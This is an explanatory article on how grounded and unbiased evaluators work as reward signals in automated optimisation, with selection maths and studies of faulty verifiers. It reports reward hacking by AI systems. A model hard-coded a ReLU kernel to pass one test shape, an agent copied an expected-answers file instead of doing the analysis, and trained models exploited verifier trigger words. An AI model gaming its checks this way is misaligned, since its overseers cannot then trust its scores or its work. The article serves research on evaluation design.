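# Grounded and unbiased evaluators as reward signals in automated optimisation

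## What do "grounded" and "unbiased" mean for an evaluator?

In automated optimisation, a machine searches for better programs, training methods or designs by making proposals, having them scored and building on those that score well. The *evaluator*, which scores each proposal, can be a test suite, a measurement, a statistical model, a language model or a person. An evaluator is *grounded* if its scores come from what a proposal does when someone runs or uses it. It is *unbiased* if its errors do not systematically favour some proposals over others. An evaluator can have either property without the other, so a measured score is not necessarily a fair one. This is easy to miss because the machine learning literature uses both words loosely and seldom as a pair.

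### The loop and where the score enters

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind system that uses large language models (LLMs) to improve programs in a loop. In each turn, a controller draws a parent program from a database, along with a few other past programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt. An LLM proposes edits, which the controller applies to the parent to produce a new program, the *candidate*. The evaluator runs the candidate and returns one or more numbers, and the controller stores the program and its numbers in the database.

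The score influences which programs become parents in this cycle. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system feeds some of the better-scoring programs back to the LLM, and that their high-scoring offspring form the basis of later generations. The prompt usually also includes the scores of earlier attempts. A human decides what counts as good only once, by writing the evaluator. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for customers of the system, AlphaEvolve cannot search on a problem at all if a person has to judge each solution by hand.

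Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, uses the score differently. In the standard set-up, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) restate in *Correlated Proxies*, a policy π gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and every action earns a reward R(s, a). Training changes the policy so as to raise its return,

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …],

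where E is the average over everything that may happen under the policy and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, discounts later rewards. When the policy is a language model, the action is a piece of text and the evaluator is often a second model, called a reward model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models do the same job as the metrics researchers use to monitor a finished system: both take in generated content and return a measure of how good it is. What differs is the use. AlphaEvolve's score changes the stock of programs and leaves the LLM as it was, whereas a reward changes the thing that makes the proposals. An error in the reward therefore ends up in the trained model's habits.

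### Three parts of a score

Let x be a candidate and V(x) its *true value*, meaning how good it is by the goal the designers have, whether or not anyone can measure it. The score is then

S(x) = V(x) + b(x) + e.

The term e is *noise*, random error that averages zero and changes from one scoring to the next, so averaging repeated scores reduces it. The term b(x) is *bias*, the error that remains after averaging any number of scores for the same candidate. Statisticians have long split error this way, and *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a work on combining forecasts, divides any estimate's deviation from the truth into the same two components.

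A loop compares candidates, so what counts is the difference between two scores:

S(x) − S(y) = [V(x) − V(y)] + [b(x) − b(y)] + [difference in noise].

If the bias b is the same for both candidates, it cancels when they are compared. Suppose program x takes 80 milliseconds, program y takes 90, and the timer adds 5 milliseconds of overhead to each. The readings are 85 and 95, so the ranking is still correct. Now suppose the timer has no overhead but misses 20 milliseconds of work that y hands to a second processor. The readings are 80 and 70, so the optimisation loop keeps y, the slower program. Leaving noise aside, the ranking flips whenever the bias in favour of the worse candidate exceeds the better one's real lead.

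A constant error doesn't change a ranking, but it does distort the estimate of how good the winner is. KernelBench, for example, tests how well language models write GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors) by measuring their speed-up over the kernels in PyTorch, a standard software library. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual protocol times PyTorch with a common hardware acceleration switched off. Switching it on cut the average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, from 1.67 to 0.88 on the benchmark's middle level, so kernels that had looked faster than PyTorch turned out to be slower. But every kernel written for a given problem is compared with the same PyTorch time, so the slow baseline multiplied all their speed-ups by one factor (a constant b after taking logarithms) and could not have changed which came first. A loop working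 on a single problem would have chosen the same kernel but wrongly reported that it was faster than PyTorch.

The formula assumes that S and V share a scale. A loop that only ranks candidates can use any scale that gives better candidates higher numbers. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the rewards also matter, because the return averages them.

### Grounded: where the information comes from

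An evaluator is grounded when its score is caused by what the candidate does when run or used, rather than by a description of the candidate or a prior judgement about it. Timing a program is grounded in this sense, because if the same code runs on a slower processor, the measured time rises. A reviewer who reads only the code would give the same verdict whichever processor ran it.

Under this definition, a grounded score can be inaccurate or measure the wrong thing. Grounding also comes in degrees. To improve the way Google assigns computing jobs to machines, Novikov and colleagues scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed historical snapshots of the company's workloads. The rules ran in a model of the data centres, so the scores were grounded in the rules' behaviour but only indirectly in their effect on the real data centres. That effect was measured directly after deployment,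 when the winning rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, in line with the simulation.

Other authors use "grounded" in several ways. Novikov and colleagues call their search grounded because it executes code, which fits the causal definition. The "externally grounded verification" in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) nearly fits it too, since a separate process with no access to an agent's conversation checks progress against databases, version control and web analytics. David Silver and Richard Sutton's "grounded rewards" likewise come from the environment. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do open-ended research, uses the word in a much weaker sense. Its "artifact-grounded" score is meant as the feedback for a self-improving research loop, but an LLM assigns it after examining the evidence. The evidence may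 well improve the LLM's judgement, but the score is still a judgement. From here on, "grounded" has only the causal sense.

### Unbiased: over which candidates?

An evaluator is unbiased over a range of candidates if its average error b(x) is the same for every candidate x in that range. This is looser than the textbook definition, which requires the average error to be zero, because an optimisation loop can tolerate a constant error. It is also stricter, because it must hold for every candidate the search may reach, so an evaluator whose errors merely cancel out across a typical batch is not unbiased in this sense.

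The range matters because people choose and check evaluators on ordinary candidates. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. The goal is a short total commute. A designer might reward average speed instead, which makes it a *proxy*: a quantity that an evaluator scores in place of the true value because it is easier or quicker to obtain. Under a standard model of human driving the choice looks sound, since higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when they trained a policy to maximise average speed, commutes became worse than under the ordinary driving they had started from. The reward formula had not changed, but training had moved the cars into situations that ordinary driving almost never produces, and in those situations the correlation between speed and commute time broke down.

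An evaluator can pass a fair check and still fail in use. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 contains a trick that earns 50 undeserved points, and the evaluator is exact on all the rest. The average bias is 0.005 points. A designer who compares the scores of 200 random candidates with their true values has about a 2% chance of encountering the trick. A search that scores 50,000 random candidates would encounter it about five times, and each time the trick would go to the top of the list. A real search builds on candidates that scored well, so one success leads to variants. Selection also has its own effect on errors, even purely random ones. Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen in mathematics, where the evaluator sometimes had to approximate a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, by checking it at many separate points. That check is good enough for most functions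 one would think to try, but AlphaEvolve found loopholes of this kind, which the mathematicians called a "cheating phenomenon".

### One loop, four evaluators

Suppose a loop rewrites a program to make it faster. The program's true value is the speed at which it correctly answers the requests users will actually send. There are three candidates: the original, a real improvement written in a dense and unusual style, and a tidy-looking program that has the answer to one well-known test input hard-coded and is slightly slower on everything else. The figures below are invented run times in milliseconds, as four evaluators might report them.

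| Evaluator | Original | Real improvement | Memorised answer | The loop keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True run time* | *100* | *80* | *105* | |
| Run time on a fair sample of real inputs (grounded, unbiased) | 101 | 79 | 106 | Real improvement |
| Run time on one fixed benchmark (grounded, biased) | 100 | 80 | 10 | Memorised answer |
| Averaged forecasts of independent experts (not grounded, unbiased) | 97 | 83 | 107 | Real improvement |
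| Estimate by an LLM that reads the code (not grounded, biased) | 95 | 110 | 85 | Memorised answer |

Novikov and colleagues came close to testing on a fair sample of real inputs when they used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini, Google's language model. They collected the input shapes that users of the kernel actually had and timed each candidate on the real chips. They let the search change only how the kernel divides up its work, so the result stayed correct by construction. They used half the shapes in the search and kept the other half as a *held-out test*, which is hidden from the optimiser and plays no part in choosing among candidates. The new kernel was on average 23% faster than the one experts had tuned, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

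The held-out half was there because an evaluator that reuses one sample of inputs repeats the same sampling error at every scoring. By the definitions above, that error is a bias in favour of candidates that happen to suit those inputs. If the evaluator drew fresh inputs for each scoring, the error would be noise and would average out. A large fixed sample keeps the bias small but doesn't remove it.

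**One fixed benchmark.** Here the sample of test inputs is narrow enough for a program to recognise. KernelBench tests kernels on random numbers between 0 and 1. One of its problems is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that returns the input unchanged if it has the shape used in the test. The test contained no negative numbers, so the answer was correct, and the measured speed-up was 374-fold. The timing was accurate and came from a real processor, but the kernel would have failed on the first negative number. Zhang and colleagues now rerun each kernel on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, which affected the results on 11.6% of problems. Unlike the slow PyTorch baseline, this error changes rankings, because it benefits only the kernels that exploit it.

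Suppose expert engineers read each program and predict its run time without running it, and the evaluator averages their forecasts. If each engineer's forecasts scatter around the true run time with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the average of 25 independent forecasts has a standard deviation of 20/√25 = 4 milliseconds. That is small enough to tell an 80-millisecond program from a 100-millisecond one most of the time. The engineers can also see the memorised answer in the code and discount it. This evaluator never observes the programs' actual run times, but it ranks the programs better than the stopwatch on the fixed benchmark does.

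All this assumes that the engineers share no systematic error. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) studied forecasts from geopolitical tournaments and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. If all the engineers underrate the same unfamiliar technique, averaging their forecasts will not correct the error. The evidence that they share no such error comes from programs they have judged before, so it may not apply to the strange candidates a search turns up. Where forecasters share no systematic error, though, their forecasts can be a better training signal than outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares rewarding a model that predicts world events by what happened with rewarding it by the odds on a prediction market. It favours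 market odds where similar events are few, because a single yes-or-no outcome is weak evidence of what the odds should have been. Where similar events are many, it favours outcomes.

An **LLM judge** is a language model that reads a candidate, or a report of it, and gives a score. The one in the table rates familiar-looking code as fast, so it scores the real improvement too low and the memorised answer too high. This style bias is an invented example, but researchers have measured similar ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists biases towards answers in a certain position, long answers and the judge's own output. It also cites the figure that led people to accept LLM judges, roughly 80% agreement with human judges. That figure describes ordinary answers, but an optimisation loop also produces unusual ones. Another survey, *Self-Improvements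 in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), warns that an agent which improves itself against a judge is likely to over-optimise to the judge's latent biases, and recommends using a different judge to report the final result.

Google Cloud advises against using an LLM's raw marks as the live score, calling them "slow, noisy, and quick to reward-hack", and suggests distilling them into a fixed function. The function is faster and removes the noise, because the same candidate always gets the same score, but it doesn't remove bias. If the LLM gave higher marks to familiar style, a function fitted to those marks will too.

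### Neighbouring terms

A *verifiable reward* is a reward that a program can compute by checking an output against a rule, for instance by running unit tests or comparing a final answer with a known one. Such rewards are usually grounded, but they can still be biased. The ReLU kernel, for example, received a verifiable reward. Chen and colleagues rank tests and benchmarks below formal proof checkers because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

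*Ground truth* means the reference that a researcher treats as correct, and despite the name it can be partly opinion. Lee and colleagues describe a forecasting system for which Halawi and colleagues defined the ground truth as a 15-point range from the market's forecast towards the actual outcome. If the market was at 60% and the event happened, any prediction from 60% to 75% counted as correct, but 95% did not.

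*Goodhart's law*, in Gehrmann's wording, is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. In the formula, b(x) may be nearly constant over the candidates that existed when someone adopted the measure, but vary widely over those that people or machines later produce to score well on it. The law applies to both grounded and ungrounded measures.

*Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting the evaluator without achieving the goal. Researchers who want to count cases need a more precise definition, but they do not agree on one. Laidlaw and colleagues say it occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward on ordinary behaviour, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps that definition. *SpecBench* (2026), which concerns coding agents,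 applies the label whenever an optimisation improves the public score the agent is working towards but not a private one. A change that raises the public score and leaves real performance unchanged is therefore hacking under the *SpecBench* definition but not under Laidlaw's. The *SpecBench* definition is easier to apply because it needs only a second test, but it does not distinguish exploitation from bad luck. A kernel that runs 2% faster than the reference in the public test and 1% slower in the private one counts as a hack, even though timing noise could account for both results.

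## What does repeated selection do to noise and to bias?

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate selects for evaluator error as well as quality, because either can put a candidate on top. If the error is noise, scoring more candidates still yields a better winner, though the gain is smaller than with a perfect evaluator, whereas if the error is bias, the winner can get worse. *Best-of-n*, the simplest kind of selection, is enough to show the difference. The loop draws n candidates at random, scores each once and keeps the top scorer.

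### The best of n noisy scores

Suppose there is no bias, and the true value V and the noise e are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score S = V + e then has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. If m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the winning score among n candidates averages √2 · m.

V and e have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

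E[V | S = s] = s/2.

The winner's expected true value is therefore half of √2 · m, or m/√2. The other half of its expected score is noise. For 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, m is 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24, and the winner's expected true value is 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29, so choosing from more candidates still yields a better winner on average. At n = 1,000 the winner scores 4.58 on average, and reporting that score without a statistical correction overstates its true value twofold.

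If the noise has variance σ² instead of 1, the same argument gives a true value of m/√(1 + σ²). Noise shrinks the gain from selection by the same factor for every n and never turns the gain into a loss.

### The best of n with a rare exploit

Now let one candidate in 1,000 be an exploit, which always gets the highest score and has a true value of −3, three standard deviations below average. The chance that n candidates include at least one exploit is P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If they do, the exploit wins. If they don't, the previous calculation applies. The winner's expected true value is therefore

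(1 − P) · m/√2 − 3P.

| Candidates scored | True value of winner, noise only | Chance of an exploit | True value, noise and exploits | True value, exploits but no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.32 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | −1.05 | −0.71 |
| 5,000 | 2.60 | 99.3% | −2.96 | −2.96 |

With both noise and exploits, the true value peaks at about 1.37 near n = 60. Beyond about 540 candidates, the loop does worse than picking one at random. The winning score keeps rising, so the loop's own records show only progress. The true value also collapses in the last column, where the evaluator has no noise.

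The size of the collapse depends on the exploit's true value, set here at −3. If the exploit were average, with a true value of 0, the winner's value would fall back towards 0. It would still rise and then fall, because any exploit worth less than the best honest candidate eventually replaces that candidate as the winner.

Real loops also build on their winners, which widens the difference between noise and bias. Suppose that in each round the loop makes 100 variants of the current best program, and each variant changes the true value by a standard normal amount. If every scoring adds fresh noise of variance 1, each round raises the true value by 1.77 on average, or 17.7 over ten rounds. The last winner's score is too high by only 1.77, because the noise in earlier winners' scores does not carry over to their descendants. If the error is instead a bias that variants inherit, and that also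 changes by a standard normal amount in each variant, the true value still rises by 17.7, but the score is too high by 17.7 as well, because the bias accumulates. This example assumes that bias is unrelated to quality. If variants gain bias at the expense of quality, as an exploit does, the accumulation works against the goal.

### What averaging removes

Averaging k independent scores of the same candidate divides the noise variance by k but does not change the bias. It also leaves fewer scorings for other candidates. With a budget of 1,000 scorings and noise of variance 1, scoring 1,000 candidates once gives a winner worth 2.29, scoring 250 candidates four times gives 2.52, and scoring 100 candidates ten times gives 2.39.

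Averaging repeated evaluations helps more when more of the evaluator's error is noise. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, score pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed. The successful attempt got the higher score in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation, and in 77.5% with the average of 16.

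Averaging 16 scores raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, a much smaller improvement than we would expect if noise were the only problem. If every pair had the same quality gap and every error were independent normal noise, an accuracy of 74.7% would correspond to a gap of about 0.67 standard deviations. Averaging 16 scores would cut the noise to a quarter, which would increase the gap to 2.66 standard deviations and the accuracy to 99.6%. That figure is too optimistic because real pairs vary in difficulty, but the observed 77.5% is far below it. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to biases that the evaluations share on harder examples.

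Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) measured noise and bias separately in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. They had a language model write 128 solutions to each problem and then score its own solutions in rounds. In each round, they shuffled the solutions into groups of four, had the model score the solutions in each group together, and added the scores to a running average. They tested Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B on contest mathematics, programming problems and puzzles.

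Their measure of error is the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one incorrect solution, in which the incorrect one scores at least as high. Let p be the probability that the procedure misranks a particular pair. Then

p = p² + p(1 − p),

where p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance. A pair that comes out wrong half the time contributes 0.25 to each, while a pair that always comes out wrong contributes 1 to the squared bias and nothing to the variance. Buvanesh and colleagues estimated p by running the whole procedure 20 times.

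Increasing the rounds of scoring from 10 to 20 reduced the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. At 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, and by extrapolation it would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds. The accuracy of the chosen solution levelled off at an average of 14.3 percentage points below the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 solutions was correct. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, chose among eight of its own attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, accuracy also levelled off, about 9 points below the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt.

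The floor exists because averaging makes each pair's ranking more consistent, whichever way it leans. More rounds push p towards 0 if the correct solution has the higher average score, and towards 1 if the incorrect solution does. One contest problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. A wrong solution assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and so missed the smaller answer. Scored alone, it got 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 evaluations, and another thousand would hardly have changed its average. Scored in groups of four, it got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20, because solutions with the other answer drew attention to the faulty assumption.

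### Training on a faulty verifier

In reinforcement learning the evaluator is often a *verifier*, which gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to all others. Suppose it errs at random, accepting a fraction α of wrong answers and rejecting a fraction β of right ones. A wrong answer then earns α on average and a right one earns 1 − β, a difference of

J = 1 − α − β.

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers, J = 1 − α − β, shrinks from 1 to 0.5, but right answers still earn more, and no kind of wrong answer earns more than another. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. In its mathematical model, wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative, while at J = 0 nothing is learned. As long as J is positive, random errors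 therefore change the speed of learning but not its final result. When the researchers trained a small language model to write Python code with artificial errors in the reward, learning reversed at J = 0, as predicted.

A trainer who knows α and β can undo the shrinkage, because the adjusted reward (S − α)/J equals the true reward on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a correction of this kind to obtain an unbiased training signal. The correction also adds noise, because dividing by a small J magnifies every fluctuation.

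Random errors can do more harm in real training runs than in the model of Rad and colleagues. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that they mostly slow learning, but also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a penalty holds the model close to its starting point. In one of the experiments reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on a mathematics benchmark with clean rewards and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, where J is still 0.4.

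For errors of any kind, there is a limit on how far a faulty verifier can distort a single training step. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the average reward fastest. For a verifier with output S it is

g = E[S · ∇log π(a | s)],

where ∇log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. Compare the gradient under the faulty verifier with the gradient under an exact one. Wherever the two verifiers agree, the difference is zero. Wherever they disagree, their outputs differ by exactly 1, so the difference is at most as long as the longest ∇log π(a | s), whose length is G. Averaging over everything the policy does gives the bound that Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*:

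length of the gradient error ≤ G · ε,

where ε is the share of the policy's actions on which the verifiers disagree. Their proof assumes a fixed distribution of states and leaves out the clipping and normalisation that practical training methods add.

Even when ε is small, the bound G · ε may be large compared with the true gradient. By the same argument, the true gradient is at most G times the share of actions that deserve a reward. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a verifier that is wrong 1% of the time could produce a gradient error ten times that limit.

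The bound also does not depend on the direction of the error. If the verifier flips a random fraction ε of its verdicts, the expected gradient is (1 − 2ε) times the true gradient, so the step is shorter but in the right direction. A systematic error on the same fraction of actions can turn the expected gradient in any direction.

ε describes the current policy, and training changes that policy. An exploit that appears in 1% of answers today may appear in all of them a hundred steps later, so a small initial ε does little to predict final performance. Yuan and colleagues make no claim about final performance.

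In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how much the type of error matters. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, where an exact verifier is trivial to write, and added one type of error at a time. The table gives the percentage of new problems that the trained models solved on the first attempt.

| Error added to an exact verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
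|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Both trigger words made the reward useless for judging arithmetic, but "python" did more harm than "Certainly". With "Certainly", the models put the word before a mostly sound calculation, received the full reward and stopped improving. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code and gave an arbitrary number as its output, so training reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers. Across dozens of three-word triggers, the result depended on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than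 average. Rare phrases that appeared in bad answers tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

The initial error rate was a poor guide to the final result. In one experiment the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and within about 50 steps it accepted nearly every wrong answer. When Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerated range by allowing errors on one side only, the initial error rate fell but the final result got worse, apparently because the models learned to overshoot or undershoot. When the trigger "python" earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the models no longer exploited it, and training went almost as well as with the exact verifier.

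Errors that reject good answers do less harm if the model can avoid them by answering differently. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected everything in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. If the verifier is biased against all answers to some type of question, the model can't avoid the errors and learns nothing from those questions.

### From overoptimisation curves to heavy tails

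Experiments on reward models show a rise and fall similar to that in the exploit calculation. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised against the proxies. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward rose with the square root of K, the KL divergence from the original model, and later declined. K measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved. This pattern, known as *overoptimisation*, occurs in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

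The rising part of the curve matches the noise calculation. For best-of-n, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is close to ln n when n is large, and the expected maximum m grows roughly as √(2 ln n), so the gain grows roughly as √K. The decline requires an error that gets worse for the candidates that optimisation favours. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work has shown that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n methods.

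Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, but Aouad and colleagues supply one. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters, then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The highest gold reward reached with any amount of selection grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 11%. Their theory also implies that the amount of optimisation a proxy can support, measured by K, grows only with log M. The trend held when they added enough noise to reverse 33.6% of the labels. They have not tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

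The decline can begin early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the average proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, a difference of only 14 answers. In a larger comparison, on 320 questions before and after the full 476 steps, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, which is harder to attribute to chance. The trained model's answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon.

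Selection can fail even when the error is unrelated to quality, if the error is occasionally enormous. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses selecting candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, where the score is the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error's tail is light enough, as a normal distribution's is, and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the expected true value of the selected candidates without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a much lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings their expected true value back to the average of all candidates, because an extreme score then most likely comes from a huge error on an ordinary candidate.

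This qualifies the noise calculation, which assumed normal errors. A timer that very rarely reports a run time of almost zero could spoil a large best-of-n selection even if it treated all programs alike. The remedy still depends on whether the error is noise or bias, because timing the top few programs again would expose a random glitch but reproduce a systematic one. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, but they caution that error and true value are probably not independent in practice. This matters because, in the exploit calculation, the candidates with the largest errors are also the worst, so selection ends up choosing candidates far worse than average.

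### When a noisy evaluator beats a precise one

In the exploit example, the table above compares an unbiased evaluator whose noise has variance 1 with a noiseless one that rewards exploits. The noiseless evaluator selects the better winner at n = 10 (1.49 against 1.09) and at n = 100 (1.98 against 1.77). The noisy evaluator becomes better at about 150 candidates and is much better at 1,000. This crossover moves to about 400 candidates if the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and to about 1,700 if the noise has variance 1 but exploits are ten times rarer, at one in 10,000. A precise but biased evaluator is therefore the better choice for a short search, or where the alternative is very noisy. Making exploits rarer raises the crossover roughly in proportion, but a loop that scores tens of thousands of candidates would pass all of these crossovers.

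Some biases have no crossover. If b varies between candidates like a normal variable unrelated to true value, with standard deviation 0.5, a single round of selection treats it like noise of that size. At n = 100 the winner's true value averages 2.24, against 1.77 for the unbiased evaluator with noise of variance 1, and the biased evaluator does better however large n is. The unbiased evaluator matches it only by averaging four scores per candidate, and does better with more than four.

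Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier's biased errors can do more or less harm than random ones. Qwen scored 82.2% when trained with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but only 0.6% with one that was exact except for answers containing "python". OLMo scored 93.0% with a verifier that consistently rejected one style of formula and 80.0% with one that rejected half of all right answers at random. The consistent errors did less harm because the model could stop using that style. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which incomplete unit tests let some wrong programs through. The tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not affect accuracy on held-out problems. The share of undeserved passes did not grow over 800 training steps, so the model did not learn to exploit the bias.

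## How can a score measured in the world still be biased?

The ReLU kernel didn't work, even though the clock that timed it was accurate. Measuring what a candidate does avoids the errors of judging it by a description, but the score can still be misleading. The measure may leave out part of the goal, the measured cases may be unusual, or something other than the candidate may have affected the outcome. The candidate may also be able to interfere with the measurement, and a result from a small experiment may not hold at full scale. Each of these is a bias if it helps some candidates more than others.

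### Where the bias gets in

Most measures cover only part of the goal. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, writes automatic checks for office work done by AI agents, such as spreadsheets and financial memos. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took 38 such tasks and corrupted the most important number in each finished document. All 38 checkers had passed the usual test of giving full marks to a correct reference answer, but none failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number but counted it as one item in a weighted average, so the score fell by only between 0.4% and 10.7%.

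Leaving a quality out of a score does most harm once optimisation starts to sacrifice that quality. Suppose a candidate divides one unit of effort between a measured quality and an unmeasured one, with a share a going to the measured quality. Let the score be √a and the true value √a + √(1 − a). As the search raises a from 0.1 to 1, the true value climbs from 1.26 to 1.41 at a = 0.5, then falls to 1.00. The score rises throughout, and the measured quality really does improve. A count of new sign-ups can mislead in the same way if the quickest way to raise it is to remove email verification.

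A measure that covers the whole goal can also be biased if it is taken on the wrong cases. Suppose program x answers short requests in 10 milliseconds and long ones in 100, while program y takes 20 and 60. If nine-tenths of the test requests are short, x averages 19 milliseconds and y averages 24, so the loop keeps x. But if half of the users' requests are long, x averages 55 milliseconds in actual use and y averages 40. Sometimes the candidate changes which cases count. If the test harness ignores runs that time out, a version of x that hangs on every long request averages 10 milliseconds and beats both the original x and y.

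Causes other than the candidate being tested can also change the outcome. Say an online shop takes 1,000 orders a day in November and would take 1,300 in December whatever its website looked like. A new design that loses 5% of orders, launched in December, brings in 1,235 and appears to be a success. Outside causes that affect candidates at random add only noise, but an optimisation loop tests candidates one after another, so any trend over time biases the comparison between earlier and later ones. If orders are already growing by 1% a week, a series of designs that have no effect on orders will look like steady improvement. Showing the old and new designs to randomly chosen visitors in the same week would remove this bias.

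The errors described so far still require the candidate to do something well, if only on the wrong cases. A candidate that can access the measuring apparatus can score well without doing the task at all. One of Scale AI's tasks asked for two financial risk reports. Shi and colleagues found that an agent had skipped the analysis, opened the file of expected answers with a text-extraction tool and copied them word for word, and that its reports passed. The risk depends on what candidates can access. An agent with a command line and an internet connection has many more opportunities to do this than a function that only receives and returns numbers.

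A loop that develops training methods usually tests them on small models, because large ones cost too much. Suppose method x gives an error rate of 40/N^0.10 per cent and method y gives 50/N^0.15 per cent, where N is the model's size in millions of parameters. At 10 million parameters, x has the lower error rate, at 31.8% against 35.4% for y. The curves cross at about 87 million, and at 10 billion y has the lower rate, at 12.6% against 15.9% for x. The small experiment measures both methods correctly, but it favours methods that do well at small sizes over those that improve faster as models grow. Google's rule for assigning computing jobs carried over from simulation to real data centres, but a method that automated researchers found on small models did not help a production model.

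### Unit tests as a reward: the Qwen study

Several of these errors appear together in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen language models. The team uses three dimensions to rate the rewards with which it trains coding agents. *Scalability* is whether a signal can practically be produced in the quantities that training needs. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intention the signal reflects. *Robustness* is whether the signal stays faithful on unusual or adversarial inputs and under the pressure of training. Faithfulness roughly corresponds to a small error on ordinary candidates, and robustness to a lack of bias over all the candidates that training may reach, but grounding is not one of the three dimensions.

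The team argues that most methods achieve only two of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests are scalable and relatively robust but check only a small part of what the user wants. LLM judges are scalable and faithful, but a model that keeps improving learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale. The team's own results suggest that unit tests are less robust than it claims.

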